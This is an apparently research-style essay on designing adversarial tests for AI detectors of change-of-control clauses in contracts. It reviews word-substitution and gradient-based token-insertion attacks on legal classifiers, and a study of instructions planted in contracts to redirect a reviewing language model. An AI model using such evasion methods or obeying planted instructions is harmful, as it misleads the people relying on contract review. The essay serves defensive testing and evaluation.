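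Unusually worded clauses are hard to find because the corpus labels contracts by type and by party but does not mark individual clauses. A search for familiar phrases would miss unusual wording, and a search with a detector would leave out any clause the detector misses, so lawyers would have to read whole contracts. In the CUAD test set, about one contract in four has a change-of-control clause. If one in twenty of those clauses were unusual enough to use, the lawyers would read about 80 contracts to find each one and 4,800 to build a set of 60.

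The filings also contain a different mix of contracts than a data room does. Companies file only contracts that are important to them and outside the ordinary course of business. Adelson and Nyarko's classifier put 39% of the filings under employment and 29% under loans, shares and other financing, compared with 7% for services and supply and 3% for leases. About 29% of the filings are amendments, some of which contain only the changed text.

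An unusual clause from a filing also has no original to compare it with. If the detector misses the clause, the tester can't tell whether the detector would have found a familiar wording in the same place. Filings are therefore more useful as a source of ordinary clauses, and of whole contracts to put the rewordings in.

Lawyers can write the rewordings themselves. They know which changes of wording are safe, and they can restructure a contract, for instance by moving the licensor's right into a definition. But at half an hour each, 360 rewordings would take 180 hours and cost between $90,000 and $162,000 at the hourly rates Hendrycks and colleagues reported. Lawyers are also no better than anyone else at telling which words a detector relies on, and one lawyer's habits can shape a whole test set.

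In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) studied a different attack, in which the counterparty plants instructions to the reviewing model in the contract. They tested eleven filters meant to catch such instructions, first on their own set and then on new instructions written by a language model that had not seen that set. Most filters did about as well on the new instructions, but two did much worse, which suggests that those two had responded to particular phrases in the original set. A set of reworded clauses from a single writer could cause the same problem, so a tester who relies on lawyers should use several and have them work separately.

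Until a few years ago, researchers mostly altered text by machine, one word at a time. The best-known program is TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). It first estimates how much each word contributes to a classifier's answer. Starting with the most influential word, it tries substitutes of similar meaning until the answer changes, rejecting any that alter the sentence too much according to an automatic similarity measure. The ranking accounts for much of the attack's success. When the program picked words at random instead, the classifier's accuracy under attack was more than 45% higher on all three datasets.

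Such searches can sharply lower a classifier's measured accuracy. In experiments by Tonni and colleagues, TextFooler lowered the accuracy of a film-review classifier from 91% to 16%. But the altered sentences are often unnatural English. In one of them, a film's "paper thin supporting characters" became "paper lean favours qualities". Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had people judge the substitutions made by four such programs, and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve the meaning.

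Word substitution would distort contracts even more. "Rescind" can replace "terminate" in ordinary English, but rescission usually unwinds a contract from the start, while termination ends it for the future. If a detector missed many clauses reworded this way, the most likely reason would be that the substitutions had changed what the clauses meant. Word substitution also cannot split a clause in two or move it into a definition.

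Language models have largely replaced word-substitution programs, because they can rewrite whole sentences and produce hundreds of fluent versions in an hour. When Przybyła and colleagues used them against misinformation classifiers, the method outperformed word substitution in most settings, and linguists usually judged its versions closer in meaning to the originals. Classifiers built on larger models were not necessarily harder to fool.

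Mistakes in a language model's rewordings are hard to spot because the text is fluent. Przybyła and colleagues noticed that language models, especially small ones, often left out important parts of long sentences, so the researchers first split their texts into short fragments. Change-of-control clauses are long, and leaving out an exception or notice period changes the parties' rights even though the sentence still reads well. A model may also return to standard legal phrases, because most of the contracts in its training data use them. If the same model writes the rewordings and serves as the detector, the result may be a poor guide to how other detectors perform.

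The practical choice is to have language models draft the rewordings that stay within one clause, and have lawyers correct these drafts and write the rewordings that restructure the contract. Both kinds then go through the checklist.

### The 2022 attack on a detector of unfair terms

Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022) appear to have published the only attack aimed directly at a contract clause detector, in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*. They pointed out that software that warns consumers about unfair terms gives companies a reason to word those terms so that the software misses them.

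Xu and colleagues took their data from CLAUDETTE, a collection of 100 terms-of-service agreements from online platforms, divided into 20,417 clauses. Legal experts had marked a clause as unfair if it created an unacceptable imbalance between the user's rights and duties and the platform's. About one clause in ten was unfair. Xu and colleagues used 40 agreements for training, 40 for development and 20 for the final test, so no agreement's clauses appeared in more than one part. The test part had 3,784 sentences, of which about 405 were unfair.

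For the detector, they took LEGAL-BERT, a language model that its developers had trained on legal text, and trained it further to label each clause fair or unfair. Then they looked for a short sequence of tokens that would make the detector label almost any unfair clause as fair. Formally, they wanted the sequence *t* that minimises the average of

*L(fair, f(x; t))*

over the unfair clauses *x*, where *f(x; t)* is the detector's output for the clause with the sequence inserted, and *L* measures how far that output is from "fair". The model's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in the input, told them which tokens were worth trying.

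Calculating gradients requires access to the model, so this attack assumes a drafter with complete knowledge of it. Once someone has found a sequence, though, others can use it without that access. Xu and colleagues searched for sequences on the development agreements and measured their effect on the test agreements, so the sequences worked on clauses that were not used in the search. With nothing inserted, the result for unfair clauses was 80.1%. The results with the sequences inserted were as follows.

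| Tokens inserted | At the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56.7% | 59.9% | 60.2% |
| 5 | 31.4% | 43.6% | 43.1% |
| 8 | 12.8% | 16.9% | 19.2% |

Many of these sequences contained word fragments or special symbols that no drafter would leave in a contract. When Xu and colleagues excluded these from the search, they still found eight-token sequences that lowered the figure to between 13.9% and 22.6%. The attack also worked on fair clauses, where one eight-token sequence lowered accuracy from 97.7% to 9.0%. In practice, this would give the user a large number of false warnings.

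Xu and colleagues introduce the 80.1% figure as an F1 score but later call it accuracy. If both 80.1% and 16.9% are shares of the unfair clauses, the detector found about 324 of the 405 before the insertion and 68 after it. Assuming the insertion did not lead the detector to find any clause it had previously missed, the attack success rate is (80.1 − 16.9)/80.1, or about 79%.

In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues chose the words to insert without using the model. They ranked words by how strongly they were associated with the "fair" label in the training data, using a measure that favoured frequent words. Inserting the top eight, all common words, into the unfair clauses cut detection to about 60%. Eight words from a similar list that favoured rare words lowered it only to about 76%, so adding extra words explains little of the drop by itself. This is the more worrying result for contract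 review, because a drafter needs only the training data to repeat it, and CUAD's labels are public.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether people would notice the insertions. They recruited 19 acquaintances who varied in age, command of English and legal experience, showed them four sentences at a time from terms of service, and asked them to pick the altered one. Participants were 21% more accurate and 19% faster when the inserted sequence could include fragments and symbols than when the search had excluded them. They spotted the sequences with the most obvious fragments more than 90% of the time. Nineteen people are too few for firm conclusions, and the participants knew that somebody had tampered with the text, while a lawyer reading a draft usually doesn't know this.

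This attack is much weaker evidence about disguised clauses than the drop to 16.9% makes it seem. Irrelevant words in the middle of a sentence leave its meaning in doubt, and the people in the study judged only whether a sentence looked altered, not whether it kept its legal effect. A licensor could hardly rely on such a clause in court. The insertions were also unlike anything in the detector's training data, and a model can fail on such input while handling ordinary paraphrases well. Conversely, software that rejects ungrammatical text would stop many of these insertions but let a well-drafted definition through.

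The experiment shows that this detector's answers depended partly on words unrelated to fairness. It is an open question whether the same is true of current language models, since LEGAL-BERT is from a much older generation and judged each clause by itself.

Legal research since then has mostly gone in other directions. Three years later, members of the same Munich group returned to CLAUDETTE in *Efficient Prompt Optimisation for Legal Text Classification with Proxy Prompt Evaluator* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025). They cited the attack as evidence that such detectors are sensitive to phrasing, but they looked for better prompts and did not test reworded clauses. In *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025) had a program replace about 15% of the words in law exam questions. Two Gemini models then did worse, though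 some of that decline may come from questions whose meaning had changed. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) tested models that choose the statute for a case by adding misleading but legally irrelevant material. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples, gave only limited protection.

In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used a language model to plant omissions, contradictions and other flaws in contracts from CUAD and a second collection, producing more than 7,500 altered contracts, the largest such set. These flaws change what a contract means or make it contradict itself, so they are not disguised clauses. On the CUAD contracts, none of four models from 2024 and 2025 was more than 55% accurate at identifying whether a contract contained a flaw, which is about what guessing would achieve.

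Their quality control would still not be enough for a test of disguised clauses, where the whole result depends on whether each rewording has the same legal effect as its original. Another language model filtered the edits, and three specialists in language processing then reviewed a quarter of them and accepted 98.6%. A legal expert had confirmed only that the categories of flaw were realistic.

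### A test with 60 clauses

A manageable test could start with 60 change-of-control clauses from 60 contracts, each with different parties. The SEC's public database is a good source, but the filings should be newer than the detectors' training data. This rules out CUAD and probably most of the Material Contracts Corpus, which ends in March 2023. A random draw would be mostly employment and financing agreements, so the tester should set quotas, for example 25 supply and service contracts, 15 licences, 10 leases and 10 loan agreements. If a contract has a second change-of-control clause, the lawyers remove it, because a detector that found only that clause could be wrongly scored as finding the one under test.

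The tester then prepares nine versions of each contract.

| Version | What the drafter does | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Leaves the clause alone | 60 |
| Honest paraphrase | Rewrites it for clarity, with no attempt to avoid familiar terms | 60 |
| Synonyms | Replaces the familiar terms | 60 |
| No "control" | Describes the trigger without that word or a substitute | 60 |
| Definition | Moves the right into a definition | 60 |
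| Two clauses | Puts the trigger and the right many pages apart | 60 |
| Other heading | Works the right into a clause on another subject | 60 |
| Combination | Uses at least two of the five changes above | 60 |
| Clause removed | Deletes the clause | 60 |

That makes 360 disguised clauses and 540 contracts to run through each detector. Every kind of rewording starts from the same 60 clauses, so a difference in results between two kinds can't be due to one having easier contracts.

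The honest paraphrase is the control because it shows how many clauses the detector stops finding when they are reworded for innocent reasons. Heimann and colleagues used a similar control. They inserted attack instructions into 60 contracts from each of two collections, compared each altered contract with its original, and made further versions with harmless insertions. The filter that best separated attacked contracts from originals also reacted strongly to the harmless insertions, so part of its apparent accuracy came from detecting that a contract had changed.

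Suppose a detector finds 54 of the 60 original clauses. Of those 54, it misses 3 (6%) after the honest paraphrase and 19 after the split into two clauses, which is an attack success rate of 35%. Most of the misses after the split therefore come from the disguise rather than from ordinary rewording. If the detector had missed 17 honest paraphrases (31%), an innocent drafter would cause nearly as many misses as a hostile one, and the buyer would have a detector that handles rewording poorly in general.

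Contracts without the clause let the tester identify a detector that flags nearly everything, as Tekin's extractor did. If the tester counted any returned passage as a find, such a detector could score almost as well on the reworded clauses as on the originals and still be useless to a buyer.

Each version has to be a complete contract, with correct definitions, cross-references and clause numbers. A clause split between pages 3 and 40 can only be tested this way, and surrounding text can change the detector's result even when the clause is in one piece. One filter in the study by Heimann and colleagues detected most instructions of one type when given them alone, but flagged only 2% of the contracts that contained them. A clause detector may also miss more clauses in a full contract, although the rest of the contract could help it, for example by supplying a definition.

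The result will hold only for change-of-control clauses. When Heimann and colleagues switched the subject of the planted instructions from service levels to confidentiality, the scores of three filters changed by 0.13 to 0.40, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A tester who also cares about exclusivity or liability caps needs a separate set for each.

All of these rewordings are written before anyone runs a detector, so they represent a licensor who knows only that software will read the contract. A second round can represent a licensor who subscribes to the detector and can test wording on it. The tester takes the 54 clauses that the detector found and revises each one based on the detector's results, stopping when the detector misses the clause or after 50 attempts. This takes at most 2,700 more readings per detector. A miss counts only if lawyers confirm that the revised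 clause keeps its legal effect. The tester reports how many clauses the detector had missed after 1, 10 and 50 attempts, then runs the missed versions through the other detectors to see how many of those detectors also miss them.

The reworded clauses should stay private, because publishing them would give drafters a list of wordings that escape detection, and later models could learn the test from their training data. The tester can publish the miss rates with a general description of each kind of rewording, and give the full set to the people who maintain the detectors.

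## Checking that a reworded clause still means the same

A rewording is invalid if it changes anyone's rights or duties. If a detector doesn't flag such a clause and the tester counts that as a miss, the attack success rate will be too high.

Suppose a detector found 100 clauses in their original wording and misses 40 of them after rewording, for an apparent attack success rate of 40%. Lawyers read the 40 missed rewordings and find that 15 are invalid. Those 15 have to come out of both counts, which leaves 25 misses in 85 rewordings, or 29%.

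This correction can make the miss rate too low if the lawyers read only the misses, because some of the 60 rewordings that the detector found may be invalid too. If 10 of them are, the miss rate is 25 in 75, or 33%. Lawyers should therefore read every rewording, preferably before anyone runs a detector.

Research on text classifiers often uses a looser standard. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) counts an altered text as valid if it belongs to the same class as the original. The registered-holder clause would pass, although it gives the licensor a weaker right than the original.

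### Published attacks that fail the check

Invalid rewordings have inflated published results before. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined TextFooler and a second program that swaps words for synonyms. People compared the original and altered texts and rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The paper proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark, but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the other program's 2.70. In one film review, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its answer from positive to negative, as many human readers would.

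Earlier studies often asked people how similar the original and reworded texts were. Morris and colleagues objected that readers may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning.

They then made TextFooler stricter, allowing only closer synonyms and rejecting new grammatical errors. Ratings rose to about 4, and attack success rates on five datasets fell from 85.0–95.1% to 5.3–14.8%. Most of the original successes therefore depended on a lenient filter, although some of the lost ones were valid, because a strict filter also rejects some good substitutions.

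Language models write more fluently than these programs, but they can inflate results just as badly. In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models rewrite false claims so that a fact-checking program would no longer reject them. When Mistral-7B rewrote 375 claims by leaving out or weakening details, 78.4% of the rewrites got past one checker, but only one of those still made the original false claim.

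Filtering by similarity did not solve the problem. Using the same tactic, GPT-4.1 succeeded with 41.1% of the claims. The rate was still 40.3% after Cen and colleagues removed rewrites that an automatic measure found too different from the original, but only 2.1% were valid successes. With a different tactic and an older checker, counting only valid successes lowered GPT-4.1's rate much less, from 57.1% to 51.7%. Readers therefore can't correct a published attack success rate by applying a standard reduction.

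Cen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 repair 40 invalid rewrites that had fooled a checker. All 40 then passed the validity test, but only 9 still fooled the checker, so most of the original rewrites had escaped detection because they changed the meaning. The validity test was a program that agreed with human judges 87.5% of the time, so its percentages are approximate. It also accepted rewrites that added statements, which would be too lenient for a contract, where an added statement can create a new duty.

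### Why similarity of wording is the wrong measure

A tester with hundreds of rewordings will want software to do some of the checking, and much of the available software measures similarity. The simplest kind counts shared words, using the same formula as the CUAD scoring rule. Another kind compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that some detectors use to select passages. BERTScore matches each word with the word in the other text whose embedding is closest, then averages the similarity scores.

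Compare this clause with two rewordings:

> **Original:** The Licensor may terminate this Agreement if any person acquires a majority of the Licensee's shares.
>
> **Narrowed:** The Licensor may terminate this Agreement if any competitor acquires a majority of the Licensee's shares.
>
> **Equivalent:** Should anyone obtain more than half of the Licensee's shares, the Licensor is free to end this Agreement.

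The narrowed clause shares 14 of 16 distinct words with the original, an overlap of 0.88. The equivalent clause shares 7 of 25, an overlap of 0.28. A tester who required an overlap of 0.5 would keep the invalid rewording and reject the valid one. This will happen often, because disguised clauses lack the familiar words.

Embeddings and BERTScore handle synonyms better, but their scores barely change when a small edit reverses a legal rule. *LEXFLIP* (Baral, 2026) tested this with 373 small edits to French-language sentences from two Quebec statutes on car insurance and road safety. The edits replaced "must" with "may", for example, or multiplied an amount by ten. The edited sentences had an average word overlap of 0.93 with the originals.

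Each measure scored every original sentence against itself, against its edited version and against an unrelated sentence. Baral then calculated

*(identical − edited) / (identical − unrelated)*,

the share of the measure's working range that it uses on the edit. The result is 1 if the measure treats the edited sentence like an unrelated one, and close to 0 if it hardly reacts. The best-known version of BERTScore in the test gave 1.000, 0.982 and 0.193, so the share is 0.018/0.807, or 0.022.

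| Measure | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| Embedding (LaBSE) | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| BERTScore (CamemBERTv2) | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |
| Language model as judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Entailment in both directions | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |

All seven embedding and BERTScore measures scored between 0.022 and 0.039. Baral got far better results by testing entailment in both directions, which checks whether each text must be true if the other is.

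The DeepSeek language model scored the edited sentences an average of 6.69 out of 10 for preserving legal meaning. The score was 4.72 when "must" became "may" but 8.02 when "may" became "must", although both edits change the law. The instruction to deduct one point per error partly caused this. With a simpler instruction, the model's share of the range rose from 0.421 to 0.687, so a tester who uses a language model should try several prompts on pairs with known answers.

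A similarity measure that correlates with human ratings may still respond very little to legal edits, so a vendor can't defend a measure by that correlation alone. On a set of insurance clauses that law students had rated, the difference in length between the original and the simplified text correlated better with the ratings than any embedding, BERTScore or entailment measure did, yet it had the smallest share of the range on the legal edits, at 0.011.

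The entailment result needs some caution. Baral notes that the edits resemble the contrasts entailment models learn from, such as negation, and that no lawyer rated them. The test also included no harmless paraphrases, so it cannot show whether an entailment model would accept a valid rewording with few familiar words.

In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) edited summaries in seven ways meant to preserve their accuracy, then scored them with six programs that compare a summary with its source. On court judgments, one program's scores dropped sharply after paraphrasing, and several programs gave lower scores after logically equivalent negations. GPT-4o made the edits and no person checked them, so a few of the drops may have been justified.

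### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first. To compare a rewording with its original, the tester does the following:

1. Give the model the original first and the rewording second. A low score suggests that the rewording adds something.
2. Swap them. A low score now suggests that the rewording has lost something.
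3. Keep the lower of the two scores.
4. Compare it with a threshold chosen on pairs that lawyers have already judged.

The narrowed clause passes step 1, because if the licensor may terminate no matter who buys the shares, it may terminate when a competitor buys them. The clause fails step 2, because an investment fund could buy the licensee without giving the licensor a right to terminate under the narrowed wording. The equivalent clause should pass both steps.

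Averaging the two scores would partly hide the failure. For example, scores of 0.96 and 0.10 for the narrowed clause would average 0.53. The threshold also can't be close to 1, because the model in Baral's test gave sentences paired with themselves an average score of only 0.78.

This check also rejects some harmless rewordings. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 pairs of correct answers to the same question, one short and one long, such as "Charles Darwin" and a full sentence that also said when he published the book. The pairs' average score over both directions was only 0.291, because the long answer does not follow from the short one. In a contract, the extra detail might be a new duty, so a low score is often useful. But a clause that repeats a notice period from elsewhere in the contract would also score low without changing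 anybody's rights. A lawyer should therefore review low-scoring clauses before they are removed from the set.

Long clauses are harder for entailment models, many of which were trained on short everyday sentences and judge those correctly more than 90% of the time. *Privacy Washing* (2026) cites a model that scored only 66.3% on a 2023 test about statutes, and recommends using entailment for screening rather than final decisions.

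Koreeda and Manning (2021), in *ContractNLI*, tested entailment on 607 whole confidentiality agreements, 86% of which were too long for their model to read at once. The model was much less accurate when an exception reversed a general rule, as an exemption for transfers within a group of companies does. Accuracy, averaged over the common and the rare answer, was 66% when the exception was in the same passage as the rule, compared with 84% without such an exception. It was 45% when the exception was elsewhere, sometimes pages away, compared with 85% without one.

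The answer can also depend on how the contract defines its terms. In one of Koreeda and Manning's examples, a party may share information with its "Representatives", and only the definition shows whether they include outside advisers. The model did no worse on cases that referred to definitions, but all of those cases had the more common answer, so it could have been right without using the definitions.

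Current language models can read a whole contract, but a tester can make the task easier by replacing each defined term with its definition before running the check. In the version that hides the licensor's right in the definition of "Term", this puts the right in the sentence about how long the agreement lasts. In the two-clause version, the tester inserts the condition from clause 3.4 into clause 17.2. The tester knows which passages belong together because they wrote them.

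The checker and the detector should be different models. A model that misreads a disguised clause may both miss it when detecting and reject it as invalid when checking. The test would then exclude the valid rewordings that the detector is most likely to miss, and the measured miss rate would be too low.

### How lawyers should read the clauses

Lawyers have to make the final decision, but their judgments can vary widely too. In *JUDGEBERT*, Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) had five law students rate, from 1 to 10, how well insurance clauses kept their legal meaning after being simplified. Two students gave the same rating only 26% of the time. Baral reanalysed the ratings and found that three students averaged 7.61 and the other two 4.34.

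The students gave one overall mark and did not see the rest of the contract. Both probably made it harder for them to agree, and the legal checklist avoids both.

In a contract test, two lawyers should check the clauses without knowing the detector's answer, the kind of rewording or which version is the original. *EST-PRM* (2026), a study of programs that grade mathematical reasoning, is a useful model. Three experts checked 500 altered solutions without knowing the type of alteration or the programs' scores, and the researchers removed invalid items before calculating their results.

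Each lawyer receives one version at a time and answers questions 1 to 10 about it. The tester spreads the versions of a clause over several days so that the lawyer doesn't copy earlier answers. The tester also marks the relevant passages in every version, since the lawyers' task is to judge what the clause does, not to find it. Once both lawyers have handed in these answers, they see the original and the rewording side by side for questions 11 and 12, which require a comparison.

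Two lawyers who each accept most rewordings will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*.

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement one would expect by chance. Suppose two lawyers judge 100 rewordings as follows.

| | Second lawyer: equivalent | Second lawyer: not equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| First lawyer: equivalent | 80 | 7 |
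| First lawyer: not equivalent | 5 | 8 |

The two reviewers agree on 88 of the 100 reworded clauses. The first accepts 87 and the second 85, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.87 × 0.85 + 0.13 × 0.15, or 0.759. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.759)/(1 − 0.759), or 0.50. On the scale in *LAMUS* (2026), a study of American court decisions, this is "moderate" agreement, below the 0.70 commonly expected in legal annotation studies.

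Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly all the ratings are the same. This was the case in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which reports a kappa of −0.11 for legal experts even though their ratings matched exactly 78.6% of the time. A well-made set of rewordings has the same problem, since most of them are valid. If both lawyers accept the same 96 of 100 rewordings and each rejects two that the other accepts, they agree 96% of the time, but kappa is −0.02.

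The tester can avoid this by mixing in rewordings that are wrong on purpose, such as the registered-holder clause. Say the tester adds 40 of these. Both lawyers reject 38, and each wrongly accepts one of the other two. They still agree about 96% of the time, but kappa is now 0.90. Much of that kappa comes from easy cases, so the tester should also publish the raw counts for the real rewordings.

The tester needs a rule for handling disputed items before the reading starts. In *ACORD* (2025), a collection of contract clauses rated for usefulness in drafting, a student and two experienced attorneys scored each clause, and a panel of three to six lawyers settled disagreements. A panel is less suitable here because if two careful lawyers disagree about a clause, two judges might as well, and a licensor would probably avoid that wording.

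The tester should revise disputed rewordings only before any detector runs, and send the revised versions to new readers. Once a detector has run, the tester should drop disputed rewordings instead, because somebody who knows the results could revise them selectively. Reporting the attack success rate with and without the dropped items shows how much they matter. In the table above, the lawyers agreed that 80 rewordings were valid and disagreed about 12. If the detector missed 24 of the 80 and 9 of the 12, the attack success rate is 30% without the disputed items and 36% with them.

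In the second round of the test, the tester revises each clause until the detector misses it. This round needs two changes. The lawyers should receive the missed versions mixed with versions that the detector found. Otherwise, they will know that the detector missed every version they read. If no valid version of a clause escapes detection within the allowed attempts, that clause counts as a failed attack and stays in the total.

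### Edits that should change the answer

A detector that flags every clause would pass a test made up only of rewordings that keep the meaning. A paired test therefore also includes edits that change a clause's legal effect. The detector's answer should change after those edits and otherwise stay the same.

*Which Changes Matter?* applies this idea to models that choose the statutes for Chinese criminal cases. Its 8,000 pairs each contain a case and an altered version, and many of the alterations change which statutes apply. On the pairs where they do, GPT-5.2 scored 0.743 out of 1 for updating its answer correctly. LexGuard, a system built on GPT-5.2 that also checks the facts against formal versions of the statutes, scored 0.835.

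The results were much worse for additions that should have made no difference, such as an invented legal authority or an instruction to reach a certain verdict. GPT-5.2 kept its answer in only 5.7% of cases, and LexGuard in 26.0%. An answer could list several statutes, so adding or dropping one presumably counted as a change. These additions were also attempts to manipulate the model rather than paraphrases, so the percentages are weak evidence about reworded clauses. They are still relevant to a contract test because they show that a model can do fairly well on material edits and very badly on immaterial ones.

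For a clause detector, the harmless edits are the rewordings that the lawyers have accepted. A material edit should remove the right while keeping nearly all the words, for example by changing "the Licensor may terminate" to "the Licensor may not terminate". Contracts with the clause deleted are an easier test, because the familiar words disappear along with the right. The registered-holder edit doesn't belong among the material edits, because the detector should still report the clause.

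The test uses only clauses that the detector found in their original wording. Without this rule, a detector that never reports anything would pass on harmless edits, which keep the clause's meaning, because its answer never changes. A detector that flags everything also passes on harmless edits but fails on material ones, which change the meaning. A detector that relies on familiar phrases tends to fail on both, because it misses the reworded clause and still reports "may not terminate" after a material edit. The tester should count a clause as passed only if the detector gets both edits right.

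A miss can cost the buyer far more than a false report, so the tester should publish separate rates for misses and false reports as well as the combined score.

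## Running the test and finding the cause of each miss

Once the lawyers have approved the rewordings, the tester can run the detector on them. A buyer can use the number of misses to judge how often the detector fails, but anyone who wants to fix it also has to know why. The detector may depend on stock phrases, or it may never receive a definition that the clause relies on. It may overlook the clause because of the amount of text around it, or reassuring language may lead it to pass over the clause. The tester can usually tell these causes apart with a few extra runs on each missed clause.

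### Comparing two versions of a contract

Before the first run, the tester fixes the model version, the prompt and the threshold. The tester also saves everything the software passes to the model, including the chunks, the retrieved passages and the document type, because some misses happen before the model has read anything. A vendor may update a commercial product during the test without notice, so the tester reruns a few of the original contracts at the end to see whether the results have changed.

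Each test should run the detector on two copies of the same contract, one with the original clause and one with the reworded clause, because the choice of contract can affect the result more than the wording does. In a study of filters for planted instructions, Heimann and colleagues found that the choice of contract explained up to 97% of the variation in a filter's scores.

The tester then has to mark the correct passage again in every reworded contract. The old marking covers text that is no longer there, so a detector that found the new clause would get no credit. A clause that the drafter has split also needs its own scoring rule. In one version, for example, the trigger is in clause 3.4 and the right to terminate is in clause 17.2. If the tester marks both clauses as one passage and applies the CUAD rule, which requires an overlap of at least 0.5, a detector that finds only the shorter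 clause will be scored as having missed the passage.

Together the two clauses contain 49 different words. Clause 3.4 has 34 of them and clause 17.2 has 24, including nine that appear in both. A detector that returned only clause 3.4 would score 34/49, or 0.69, and pass, while one that returned only clause 17.2, which contains the licensor's right to terminate, would score 24/49, or 0.49, and fail.

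The tester can avoid this by marking the clauses separately and recording whether the detector returned both, one or neither. I would count only "neither" as a miss, because a lawyer who receives one of the clauses labelled as a change-of-control clause can search the contract for "Schedule 2" and find the other.

Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. If a model finds a clause in only 90% of runs even without rewording, a tester who runs each version once will sometimes blame the rewording for a chance miss. The tester can instead run each version five times and count a clause as found if the detector reports it at least three times, which lowers the probability of a chance miss from 10% to less than 1%. For the 540 contracts in the test set, this takes 2,700 runs per detector. Most trained extractors return the same answer every time and need only one run.

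### Isolating the cause

For each clause that the detector misses after rewording, the tester prepares three inputs and puts the same question to the detector each time:

1. the reworded clause alone;
2. the reworded clause with every definition and other clause that it depends on, side by side;
3. the full contract.

The original clause goes through the same steps for comparison. So does an unrelated clause of similar length, such as one about notices, because some models react to short texts whatever their content. Heimann and colleagues gave their filters ordinary contract text in pieces of different lengths. Some filters flagged almost every piece once it had 16 to 24 tokens. Another filter's flag rate was 37.3 percentage points lower at 96 tokens than at 64.

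| Clause alone | With its definitions | Full contract | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Missed | Missed | The detector relies on familiar phrases, or cannot work out what the clause does |
| Missed | Found | Missed | The model did not receive the definition, or lost it among other text |
| Found | Found | Missed | The model did not receive the clause, or lost it among other text |

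When the detector finds the clause in the second input but not in the full contract, the saved inputs usually reveal the cause. If the model never received the clause and its definition together, the software separated them. If it received them together and still missed the clause, the surrounding text probably caused the miss. If the clause never reached the model, the retrieval step missed it, perhaps because that step also relies on familiar phrases.

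Reassuring language has no row in the table because it could cause a miss with any of the three inputs. To check whether it did, the tester deletes the reassuring words and runs the detector again.

In the earlier example, a detector missed 19 of 54 clauses after the drafter had split each in two. Suppose it finds 15 of the 19 when given the halves side by side, and the saved inputs show that in 11 of those 15 contracts the software had put the halves in different chunks, so the model never received them together. In the other four, the model received both halves together and still missed the clause. A developer who knew only the attack success rate of 35% might have bought a better model, even though most of the misses came from how the software divided the contracts.

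Many vendors do not let customers see what text the model receives. In that case, the tester can move the definition next to the clause in the full contract and run the detector again. If the detector now finds the clause, the distance between the two passages caused the miss. The tester still can't tell whether the software separated the passages or the model received both and failed to connect them.

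Even a convincing explanation from a model of why it missed a clause is not good evidence of the cause. Roy Choudhury and colleagues asked four models to find and explain flaws planted in contracts. Two language models graded the explanations from 0 to 5, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the four being tested. Average grades were 3.5 to 4.4 for clarity but only 1.4 to 2.6 for completeness. When a flaw conflicted with a law, the best model named the right law less than 14% of the time. The models were explaining flaws in contracts rather than their own mistakes, which may be even harder to explain.

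The results of their two simpler tasks are hard to interpret. One task was to decide whether a contract contained any flaw. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged over 90% of the altered CUAD contracts, but only about half of the contracts it flagged had been altered, so it was flagging nearly everything. For one category of flaw, GPT-4o mini's scores imply that it flagged about 48% of the altered contracts and 82% of the unaltered ones. Overlooking flaws cannot alone produce that pattern, so something else in the test probably affected its answers.

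The other task was to decide whether a flaw contradicted the law or another part of the contract. Accuracy on CUAD contracts ranged from 47% to 64%. These results are a poor guide to how a current model handles a disguised clause, because the models tested are old and the planted flaws are not disguised clauses.

### Reliance on familiar phrases

A detector may miss a reworded clause because it relies mainly on familiar phrases such as "change of control". The tester can check this by adding the heading "Change of control" to the clause and changing nothing else. This leaves the legal effect the same in the many contracts which provide that headings do not affect meaning. If the detector then finds the clause, the phrase made the difference. If it still misses the clause, it probably failed to identify what the clause does.

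The tester should also put the heading on a clause about notices. If the detector reports this clause, it is relying on the heading rather than the text. The older classifier that Xu and colleagues attacked had this kind of weakness.

The evidence on language models is mixed. *ACORD* tests how well software finds the clauses in a collection that best fit a lawyer's request. When the request was "change of control", the models also returned clauses about "ownership changes" or a sale of substantially all assets, so they could match the term to clauses with different wording.

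However, a comparison of search methods suggests that the models did not need this ability much for ordinary clauses. The scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the best clauses come first. The short request was the clause's name, and the long one was a full question that mentioned termination, consent, mergers, stock sales and asset transfers.

| Request | Keyword search | Keyword search, re-sorted by GPT-4o |
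|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.914 | 0.775 |
| Long | 0.470 | 0.835 |

Keyword search doesn't match synonyms, so it could do this well on the short request only if many of the best clauses contained the request's words. With the long request, only one of keyword search's top five results was relevant, while all five of GPT-4o's were. This suggests that a language model can recognise change-of-control clauses from a description of their effect.

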